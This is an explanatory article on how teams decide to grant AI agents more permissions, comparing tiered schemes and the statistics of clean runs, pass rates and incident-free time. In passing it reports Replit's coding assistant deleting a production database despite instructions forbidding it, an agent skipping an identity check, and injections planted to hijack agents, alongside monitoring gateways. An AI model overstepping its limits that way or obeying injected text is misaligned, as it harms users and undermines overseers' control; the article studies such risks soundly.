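# When an AI agent counts as reliable enough to be given more permissions: clean runs, evaluation pass rates and incident-free time in production

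## How teams decide to give an agent more permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems. On a shop's help page, for example, an agent can look up an order, decide whether the refund policy covers it and send the money back, while a chatbot can only explain the policy. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, write and run code, process invoices and manage servers. In each case, someone has to decide what the agent may do and what a person must check first.

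A permission level is a defined set of actions an agent may take, together with the human review those actions require. Some schemes call it a tier or a rung. Moving an agent to a level with more permissions is a promotion, and moving it to one with fewer is a demotion.

A support agent that handles 20 refunds a day could have one of four levels of permission. At the first, it can only read order histories and flag customers who seem to be owed money. At the second, it writes up the refund and the reason for it, and a member of staff acts on the proposal. At the third, it submits the payment itself, but the money moves only when someone approves it. At the fourth, it issues the refund without approval. The model may be identical at all four levels, but the levels differ in who catches a wrong refund and whether they catch it before or after the money is sent.

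Teams add permissions in steps because an agent's mistakes do little harm when it has few permissions. A bad draft takes a minute of a reviewer's time and gives the team some evidence of how the agent would behave with more power. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, describes the usual alternative as a choice between full access and read-only access. Full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, while read-only access leaves most of the agent's value unused.

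*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a decision for developers rather than a by-product of capability. The essay sets out five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can reasonably run unattended on a simple, well-scoped task.

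The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs a calculator in the background all day has high autonomy and little agency. A permission level combines the two, so a team can give the refund agent more permissions in two ways. It can raise the largest refund the agent may submit, which makes each failure more expensive, or remove the approver, which lets more failures through. The team may therefore need different evidence for each change.

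### One scheme in detail

The design from AWS is unusually explicit about its numbers. Software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, calculated over a rolling window of its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions:

- accuracy, meaning correct completion of the task (25%)
- safety, meaning respect for boundaries and permitted tools (20%)
- consistency, meaning a stable pattern of tool use (20%)
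- compliance, which covers the quality of reasoning before acting and adherence to guardrails (20%)
- efficiency, meaning few needless retries (15%)

The score then maps to one of four tiers. AWS promotes an agent into a tier only when its score is five points above the tier's lower limit, and demotes it only when the score falls to that limit, so that agents don't switch back and forth between tiers.

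| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion into it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | none, every agent starts here | Read and list only, two tools visible |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write operations, with human approval for high-risk ones |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies going to review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with audit only afterwards |

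The system is designed to promote an agent slowly, only after its score has stayed above the threshold for the whole window. It demotes the agent immediately if safety drops below a separate floor or if it detects an injection, which is text planted in the agent's input to hijack it. A gateway outside the agent's own software enforces the tier, so the limits hold whatever the agent tries to do.

Without the separate safety floor, an agent that scored 100 on everything except safety, where it scored zero, could still reach the Trusted tier with an average of 80. AWS applies the floor on top of the average for this reason, but publishes no value for it, so each team has to choose its own. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70, but with full marks elsewhere its average would still be 94. Unless the team sets the floor above 70, that agent could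 qualify as Trusted.

AWS sets no minimum score for accuracy. If that score is simply the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 7 of its 50 tasks wrong scores 86. With full marks on the other four dimensions, its weighted average is 96.5, which is enough for the Autonomous tier. For the refund agent, the same error rate would mean nearly three wrong refunds a day, which nobody would check until afterwards. This is a worst case, because some of those errors would probably lower the agent's scores on other dimensions too, and AWS doesn't explain how raw outcomes become dimension scores. But a team that copied the weights without doing this calculation might not realize they could allow such an error rate.

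The 50-action window is also short. At one action per refund, the support agent fills it in two and a half days. The system scores outcomes after every tool call, so an "action" seems to be a single call, and at five calls per refund the agent would fill the window in half a day. Even if all 50 actions succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

Alongside the tiers, AWS runs a release gate. Every change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers an evaluation in a staging environment, where the agent is graded on a fixed set of tasks. Some of these tasks are hostile and contain injections or requests to smuggle data out. If the new version makes even one unauthorised tool call in a hostile task, it fails the gate, however well it does on the rest. A version that passes becomes the one the system rolls back to if a later version goes wrong.

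Passing the gate allows a version into live use but does not promote it, since a new agent starts at T1 whatever its test results. After release, the system continues testing by inserting synthetic cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of live traffic and checking which tools the agent called and in what order. It keeps these results out of the ordinary production metrics.

### Other schemes and their numbers

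*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) relies much more on time spent at each level. It has four levels. An Intern observes and reports, a Junior recommends actions for human approval, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal acts autonomously within a domain. Promotion requires at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, with no critical incidents. Accuracy must exceed 95% for promotion to Senior and 99% for promotion to Principal. An agent also has to pass security checks, show business value and get sign-off from named owners. Adversarial testing is required only for promotion to Principal.

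The framework lists automated refunds, within limits, as Senior work, so it applies well to the support agent. If the agent works every day, it handles 560 refunds in four weeks as a Junior, and an accuracy above 95% allows up to 27 of them to be wrong. In eight weeks as a Senior, it handles 1,120 refunds, of which up to 11 can be wrong. An agent that handled one refund a week would also be considered for promotion after four weeks as a Junior, having handled only four refunds.

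In its description of the Junior level, the Cloud Security Alliance gives the 95% figure as an acceptance rate, the share of an agent's recommendations that people approve. In its one worked example, a healthcare IT team promoted an agent from read-only to proposing fixes, and people then approved more than 95% of its recommendations without modification. An acceptance rate is easy to measure, but it can overstate an agent's reliability because a reviewer who approves everything produces a rate of 100%. The alliance lists approval fatigue among the risks at this level.

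Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, proposes a scheme built on sessions. The document is an individual draft submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. It expired on 24 November 2026 and has no standing as a standard. It gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1:

- self-assessment: does the agent's stated confidence match what the policy software then permits?
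- judgment: does it escalate to a person at the right moments?
- effectiveness: does it reach its declared goal?
- precision: how rarely does it have to undo its own actions?
- adaptability: does it adjust after a refusal?

The scoring can be strict. By default, the precision score falls to zero once the agent has to reverse 5% of its actions, so a reversal rate of 1% gives a score of 0.8.

The software recommends promotion when all five scores meet thresholds the operator has chosen, each score rests on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the last 30 days. A person must always approve the promotion. Scores also decay towards a neutral baseline of 0.5 when the agent is idle, with a default half-life of 30 to 60 days depending on the dimension, so an agent that has been idle for months cannot be promoted on its earlier record.

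The weak point is the definition of a good outcome. An agent that declares high confidence and gets permission from the policy software receives a strongly positive mark for self-assessment. It would receive that mark even for refunding the wrong customer, as long as the amount was permitted. If nobody noticed the mistake, the session could also count as a success.

*Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, gives a checklist of conditions that an agent must meet all at once: sustained accuracy above a threshold, a "statistically significant" volume of real transactions, no human corrections of high or critical severity, an intact audit trail, explanations that reviewers can assess, and a scope no wider than the activity already demonstrated. IDC rules out vendor benchmarks and demonstration environments as grounds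 for autonomy.

IDC leaves most of the numbers to the organisation. For rating supplier risk, it suggests at least 98% agreement between the AI and its human reviewers. For customer service, which includes the refund agent, it asks only for a resolution rate above the human baseline and accurate escalation within a tolerance the organisation defines. The volume condition is the least satisfactory, because IDC asks for enough transactions to "eliminate performance variance" and no finite number can do that. More transactions reduce the uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

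| Scheme | Number of runs | Score or pass rate | Time without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Window of 50 actions | 46, 76 and 96 out of 100 for the three promotions; no unauthorised tool calls in hostile tests | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance | None | Above 95% for Senior, above 99% for Principal | 2, 4 and 8 weeks with no critical incidents |
| Sato | At least 20 sessions per score | Five thresholds, which the operator sets | 30 days without a strongly negative event |
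| IDC | "Statistically significant", no figure | Set by each organisation; 98% in the supplier example | No critical corrections, over a period of unstated length |

The 50 actions and 20 sessions in the first column are minimum sample sizes, not counts of runs without failure, so an agent can fail several times within them and still gain permissions. Most of the scores in the second column come from live work rather than a fixed set of test tasks, so how hard they are to reach depends on what customers asked for that month.

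### What official guidance asks for

Public bodies have endorsed expanding an agent's permissions in steps, but have mostly left others to set the numerical thresholds. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an international scientific exchange on AI safety, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the report's principles, validated deployment, is that the criteria for releasing an agent should match its autonomy, the sensitivity of the domain and the scope of its capabilities. Developers build the test environments and grading methods. The organisation deploying the agent decides which level of autonomy to grant and under what conditions to expand or restrict it, and third parties verify the result in realistic settings. Reassessment has to continue while the agent operates. The report sets no threshold, and it describes the testing and deployment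 stage as having fewer established practices than other stages of an agent's life.

Cybersecurity agencies are more cautious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's access and when to roll it back. The agencies give no figures either, but they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Under this guidance, even a long, clean record would not justify the top tier of the AWS design for high-impact actions.

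Whether refunds fall under a ceiling of this kind is debatable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for agents in January 2026 that gives payments as an example of an irreversible action for which organisations can require human approval. It also suggests letting users require approval for purchases above an amount they choose. The Cloud Security Alliance, by contrast, treats limited refunds as routine work for an agent that acts first and notifies people later. A cap on the amount is the obvious compromise, and both documents allow for one. IMDA added best practices and case studies to its framework on 20 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

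IMDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably in the past. This is a problem for any scheme that uses human approvals as evidence of reliability. Reviewers are likely to look less closely as the agent's record gets longer, which would make later approvals weaker evidence than earlier ones. IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and auditing their approvals regularly.

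### Where the thresholds come from

None of the four schemes explains how its thresholds were derived. AWS calls its weights and tier boundaries a "starting template". The Cloud Security Alliance gives no argument for its weeks and percentages. Sato gives a short reason for each weight and half-life, but none for 20 sessions or 30 days. IDC mostly avoids the problem by leaving the values blank. The numbers may well reflect sound experience, but a team that adopts 50 actions or eight weeks cannot tell from these documents what failure rate that threshold would rule out. To find out, the team would have to start from the failure rate it can tolerate and work out how much evidence would show that the agent fails less often than that.

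That calculation differs for each of the three criteria that promotion rules use. A team that counts clean runs promotes an agent after it completes a set number of runs in which a stated checking method found no failure. A team that sets a pass-rate floor promotes an agent that reaches a minimum score on an evaluation. A team that uses incident-free time promotes an agent after a set period of live use in which nobody noticed and recorded a harmful failure.

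## What the claim "proven reliable" says

When a team calls its refund agent "proven reliable", nobody outside the team can check the claim, because it leaves out most of what a check would need. A checkable version states six things:

- the configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, prompt, tools, memory and surrounding software
- the unit in which the team counts failures, such as a run (one attempt at one task, from request to outcome), a single action or an hour of operation
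- the definition of failure, fixed in advance
- the conditions of use: which kinds of request the agent meets, and in what mix
- the tolerable failure rate, the highest rate at which granting the permission is still worthwhile
- the confidence with which the evidence rules out a higher rate

For the refund agent, the full claim might be "The configuration released on 1 March, handling requests from the shop's English-language help page, refunds the wrong person or the wrong amount in fewer than 0.5% of requests, with 95% confidence." If any part were left out, two people could agree to the claim and mean very different things by it.

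### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The unit is probably the easiest part of the claim to lose track of. Suppose a vendor advertises an agent as 99.9% reliable, and the figure refers to tool calls. If a refund takes five calls, and an error in any of them ruins it, the agent gets about 99.5% of refunds right. At 20 refunds a day, roughly 90% of days pass without a wrong refund.

A reliability claim that leaves out the agent's configuration may still be applied after the configuration has changed. Even a small change of settings can make an agent more or less reliable, and it is hard to guess which. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, running each task three times. When they removed the randomness from how the models choose words, the share of tasks completed on all three runs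 rose from 12.5% to 18% for an agent built on the model OpenCUA, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for one built on Qwen.

Defining failure in advance settles cases that people would otherwise argue about afterwards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already given the booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm resulted. A team that judges only outcomes would record a success, but checking whether the agent followed the rules would show a failure that a fraudster could exploit.

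Task instructions may also not match what the grading software checks. When Gonzalez-Pumariega's team rewrote the instructions to spell out what the software would check, the success rate of an agent using GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. In some of the earlier failures, the agent had interpreted a vague request reasonably.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own agents, working unaided on research tasks, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. An overall average would mostly depend on which of these tasks researchers gave the agents that month.

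If the claim doesn't state a tolerable failure rate, "reliable" could mean the 95% accuracy that the Cloud Security Alliance asks for at one level or the 99% it asks for at the next. A team that has watched an agent handle 20 refunds correctly can also make the same claim as a team that has watched 2,000, unless they have to state their level of confidence.

Engineers have wanted most of these parts for decades. In the classical definition, which Rabanser and colleagues take from software engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified operating conditions. They argue that the definition does not transfer directly to AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, an agent can meet requests that nobody listed at design time, and its surroundings keep changing. This seems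 right for a general assistant that browses the web, but the argument is weaker for an agent with one job, because the shop can define a wrong refund and count the kinds of request it receives. The team still has to revisit those decisions when the refund policy or the customers change.

### Why no test shows a failure rate of zero

An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong will complete 100 refunds without a mistake about 90% of the time. More generally, if an agent fails at rate *p* and its runs are independent, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is above zero for any failure rate below 100%, so a perfect record of any length can't rule out a failure rate above zero, although a longer record makes high rates less plausible.

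A test can support an upper bound on the failure rate. A 95% upper bound comes from a method that, over many uses, gives a figure below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance would also depend on what the team believed about the agent before the test. To lower the bound to 0.5%, a team needs about 600 runs without a failure, which is a month of the refund agent's work.

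### Deriving the tolerable failure rate from costs

Suppose a member of staff checks each refund before the money moves, and the check costs $2 in working time. Suppose also that a wrong refund costs the shop $400 on average, once it has counted the lost money and the time spent sorting things out. If the reviewer would have caught every mistake, removing the reviewer saves $2 on each refund and adds an expected loss equal to the failure rate times $400. Letting the agent act alone pays when

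failure rate × cost per failure < review cost saved

and the tolerable failure rate is therefore $2 ÷ $400, or 0.5%. That is one wrong refund in 200.

At 20 refunds a day, the shop saves $40 a day on review. An agent that fails at the 0.5% limit loses the shop the same amount, so the shop only breaks even, and a team should hope for a failure rate well below that. At 0.3%, the shop would gain $16 a day.

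The result depends heavily on the cost of a failure:

| Cost of a wrong refund | Tolerable failure rate | Average time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 2.5 days |
| $400 | 0.5% | 10 days |
| $20,000 | 0.01% | 500 days |

The limit in the last row is hard to check from experience. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times too high for the $20,000 case, would still have a better than even chance of getting through a month of refunds without a mistake.

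Multiplying probability by severity is standard in risk analysis, and Rabanser's team bases its safety score on the same calculation. But the simple version above depends on assumptions that are often false.

One assumption is that reviewers catch every wrong refund. If they catch only 80%, removing them adds 80% of the expected loss, and the tolerable rate rises to 0.625%. If they catch half, it rises to 1%. The arithmetic is correct, since a careless reviewer prevents less loss, but it makes poor review easier to justify abolishing. A team should at least ask whether it could improve the review instead. This matters more if reviewers pay less attention as the agent's record grows, which is the automation bias that IMDA warns about.

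The calculation also counts only what the shop pays. If the agent refuses a refund that a customer is owed, the shop may even gain money at the customer's expense. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow that, and it rejected his claim. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay damages. The airline had to pay because he sued, and most people with a small claim won't. A team that wants an accurate figure has to include the harm to others, whether or not it expects to pay for it.

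A team can also underestimate the average cost of an error if it has seen only a few. Suppose 99% of wrong refunds cost $200 and 1% cost $20,200, perhaps because a fraudster has found a way to trigger the same error repeatedly. The mean is $400, as before. But a team that has seen 20 wrong refunds has an 82% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones. In that case it would estimate the mean at $200 and set the tolerable rate at 1%, twice what it should be.

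The formula is least useful when the harm is irreversible. In another case that Rabanser's team cites, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. A company can try to put a price on such a loss, but the formula then assumes that savings on many later runs will make up for it, and those runs may never happen if the loss is large enough to close the company.

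### Matching human performance instead

Some teams ask whether the agent does at least as well as the people who did the job before. IDC's condition for customer service, for example, is a resolution rate above the human baseline. Such a standard is easy to explain to managers and customers, and teams can use it without estimating the cost of mistakes.

The human standard requires someone to measure the people, using the same definition of failure and the same mix of requests, and many companies have never done this. It can also give a different answer from the cost calculation. Say the shop's staff get 1% of refunds wrong when they decide alone, and the agent gets 0.8% wrong. The agent beats the human standard, but its mistakes still cost $3.20 per refund on average, so a $2 check that catches them is worth paying for. The shop can use the human standard to decide whether the agent should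 replace a person in making refund decisions. Most promotions instead involve deciding whether a person should check the agent's decisions, which the human standard doesn't settle.

An agent can also beat people on average while failing in ways that people don't. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that modern agents solve more tasks than the human baseline on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, yet an agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. A manager who has seen an employee issue a refund correctly ten times can reasonably stop worrying about that kind of refund, but it is less clear that the manager can do so with an agent that has the same record.

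### Capability, consistency, safety and trust

Reliability is easily confused with related ideas, especially capability. A capable agent can do hard tasks at least some of the time, but an agent reliable enough to be given more permissions fails at its actual job no more often than the tolerable rate. Gonzalez-Pumariega's team gave an agent using GPT-5 ten attempts at each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten attempts. The second figure corresponds to pass^*k*, the probability of succeeding on all of *k* attempts at a task, with *k* = 10. A single score would not show the difference between the two figures.

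The best-known capability measure, the 50% time horizon, has the same limitation. The evaluation organisation METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. But however long an agent's 50% horizon becomes, the agent can be expected to fail half the time on tasks of that length. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone. The hours refer to the human labour a model can replace, and the model itself is usually much faster (METR, 2026).

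Requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If we draw a curve of the type METR uses through those two points and extend it to the 99.5% the refund agent needs, the horizon is about two seconds.

That figure shouldn't be taken literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the simple curve has the wrong shape in this region. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects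 horizons at high success rates to grow along a similar trend to the ones it measures. A rising 50% horizon is therefore some reason to hope that reliability is rising too, but it doesn't show whether a shop's agent succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time.

Conditions of use also matter here. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data Google and OpenAI have released about their own research work. By Naam's estimate in that piece, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while projections from the benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. The OpenAI figure is rough because it includes his own correction for vague requests and faulty tools, but only an enormous correction would close a gap of that size.

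Reliability also differs from consistency, safety and trust. Consistency means getting the same result each time, so an agent that always refunds the wrong account is consistent but not reliable. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, concerns how bad the failures are rather than how many there are. Trust is people's attitude towards the agent. It can be far higher than the evidence supports, or lower, and a pleasant tone in the agent's messages may affect it more than the error rate does.

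### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have made the most thorough attempt to measure these properties separately. They looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking judge their systems, found four recurring concerns, and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Metrics | What the metrics compare |
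|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and its results |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent's conduct and a list of rules |

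Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence in everything, and is right 70% of the time, has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which refunds to check. Weakness in either worsens an agent's Brier score.

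The outcome metric shows how far the scheme separates reliability from accuracy. For each task, the score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that handles a refund correctly on three of five attempts scores 0.04, while one that succeeds on all five or fails on all five scores 1. The metric is meant to isolate unpredictability, so a team deciding on a promotion also needs the failure rate, which this kind of score doesn't show.

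The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, talks to simulated customers, and changes bookings or issues refunds, which is close to the work of the shop's agent. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser's team used only the 26 verified tasks. The agents' accuracy and calibration both looked better on those 26 than on the full 50, because a flawed answer key makes a correct and confident agent appear overconfident.

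Each agent attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded every instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Another language model read the records and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over those two years of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time, but in varying order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination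 improved only on τ-bench. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild. The most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the worst kind of harm counts as 1. An agent that did the worst kind of harm on one run in 100 would therefore score 0.99. Averaging that with three perfect scores would give 0.9975, which looks nearly perfect. For this reason, the researchers treat safety as a hard constraint, much as AWS applies a separate floor.

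They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, that they tried only one software setup per benchmark, and that a language model can make mistakes as a judge. Switching off the randomness may also have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use. They did not test deliberate attacks. The study can be used to compare models with each other, but for a promotion decision it is too small to show that an agent's failure rate is within the shop's 0.5% limit. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs, in which an agent failing at that rate would be expected to fail less than once.

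Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is automatically consistent and would not need a separate test of consistency, but they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also argue that agents with more autonomy should meet stricter requirements. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when working on its own.

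### Two hard cases

Two agents might each get 1% of refunds wrong, where each error costs $100. One fails at random, while the other always fails for the same 1% of customers, such as those who paid partly with a gift card. The tolerable error rate at $100 per error is 2%, so both agents pass.

A customer who complains and tries again will almost certainly get the right refund from the first agent, but the second agent fails the same customers every time. A promotion that brought in more gift cards could push the second agent's overall failure rate to 5% without any change to the agent.

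Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless consider a fixed, identifiable set of failures more manageable, since a team can fix the bug or build a guardrail around it. The shop could send every gift card refund to a person, which would add only two cents to the average cost of a refund. This works once the team knows which customers make up the 1%, which it can't learn from an overall rate. The conditions of use in the claim should therefore specify that the rate is below 2% for each payment method, not just across all of them. The second agent then fails the test and the first may pass. Real agents often show both patterns of failure. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

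In the other hard case, one agent sends 5% of refunds a day late, which costs the shop about $10 each time in apologies. Another exposes customers' bank details on one refund in 100,000, which costs $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per refund for both, well below the $2 saved on review. A team that applied a flat limit of 0.5% to every failure would reject the first agent and promote the second. At 20 refunds a day, the first exposure of bank details would take nearly 14 years, on average, to occur.

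So the shop needs to divide failures into classes, each with its own limit. It has to split the $2 among the classes, because if every class used the full amount, the total loss could exceed the saving. If the shop allots $1 to late refunds and $1 to wrong ones, it can tolerate a 10% rate of late refunds and a 0.25% rate of wrong ones. It could also set a limit for exposing bank details, but no record it could collect in a reasonable time would show that the agent met it. It would do better to remove the agent's access to the bank details, or to keep requiring a person to approve any action that could reveal them.

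## What a count of clean runs shows

The simplest promotion rule counts clean runs. For the refund agent, with its 0.5% limit, the exact number needed is 598.

### The bound after n clean runs

If runs are independent, the 95% upper bound after *n* clean runs is the failure rate *p* at which an agent's chance of completing them all is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An agent with a failure rate above the 95% confidence bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* runs without a failure. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

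| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | 3/*n* | Time at 20 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% | Less than a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 2.5 days |
| 598 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 150 days |
| 4,600 | 0.065% (0.1% with 99% confidence) | 0.065% | 230 days |

An agent can have a short clean record and still fail often. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, calculates that ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate of 25.9%. An agent that fails 2% of the time, four times the shop's limit, would have a 36% chance of completing the 50-action window in the AWS design without a failure. Agent Control Plane's *agent graduation ladder*, a scheme for agents that manage clusters of servers, also bases an agent's trust level on its last 50 verdicts, although an administrator can cap the level for any resource.

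Requiring 598 clean refunds can also reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would save the shop $16 a day, but it has only a 17% chance of passing. Even an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds passes just 55% of the time. Plans that allow a few failures in a longer sample reject fewer good agents.

Passing also doesn't mean that an agent will make few mistakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions lead to five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. The refund agent processes 1,000 refunds in 50 days.

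### When the count restarts after a failure

The calculation above applies to a fixed sample, where the team decides in advance to check whether the agent handles all 598 refunds correctly. A team might instead restart the count after each failure and promote the agent once the count reaches the target. The approval count in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* works this way, going back to zero whenever a reviewer rejects an action. A rolling window that has to be free of failures has the same effect.

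With restarts, every agent that can succeed at all will eventually qualify. To complete *k* clean runs in a row, an agent must first complete *k* − 1 and then do one more run, which sends it back to the start with probability *p*. If *E*ₖ is the average number of runs this takes, then *E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₖ, and the solution is

*E*ₖ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ − 1) ÷ *p*

| True failure rate | Average wait for 50 in a row | Average wait for 598 in a row |
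|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 runs (2.6 days) | 819 runs (41 days) |
| 0.5% | 57 runs (2.8 days) | 3,807 runs (190 days) |
| 1% | 65 runs (3.3 days) | About 40,700 runs (5.6 years) |
| 2% | 87 runs (4.4 days) | 8.8 million runs (1,200 years) |

Requiring a streak of 50 clean runs hardly separates these agents. On average, the one that fails 2% of the time reaches 50 less than two days after the one that fails 0.1% of the time. Requiring a streak of 598 does keep out bad agents in practice, but because the count restarts after each failure, it no longer gives 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 0.5%. An agent that fails 0.6% of the time would pass a fixed sample of 598 runs less than 3% of the time, but with restarts it would qualify after about ten months on average.

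Restarting the count of clean runs after a failure is correct if the team has changed the agent. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a fixed program as new and counting only its failure-free work since the fix. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and the earlier record gives no information about whether it did. If the team hasn't changed anything, the failure belongs in the agent's record along with the successes.

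Even legitimate restarts raise the chance of promoting a version that is over the limit. A version just over the limit has nearly a 5% chance of passing a fixed test, so a team that tries ten such versions has about a 40% chance of promoting at least one. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good causes a similar problem, though some methods are designed to handle it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for stopping once the chance of meeting a previously unseen failure is low enough. The rule controls the risk of stopping too early, but its basic version assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from a single distribution.

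### What the record predicts

The chance that the next refund goes wrong is different from the upper bound, and to calculate it a team has to state what it believed about the failure rate before the first run. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession assumes that, before any runs, every failure rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Under that assumption, the probability that the next run fails after *n* clean runs is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 8.3% after ten clean runs, 1.9% after 50 and one in 600 after 598.

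Under the same assumption, the probability that the next *m* runs will all be clean after *n* clean runs is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 598 clean refunds, the chance that the next 599 will all be clean is exactly 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive a similar result for software that runs continuously. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees the software run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has gone a month without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of going another month without one, and about an 8% chance of going another year.

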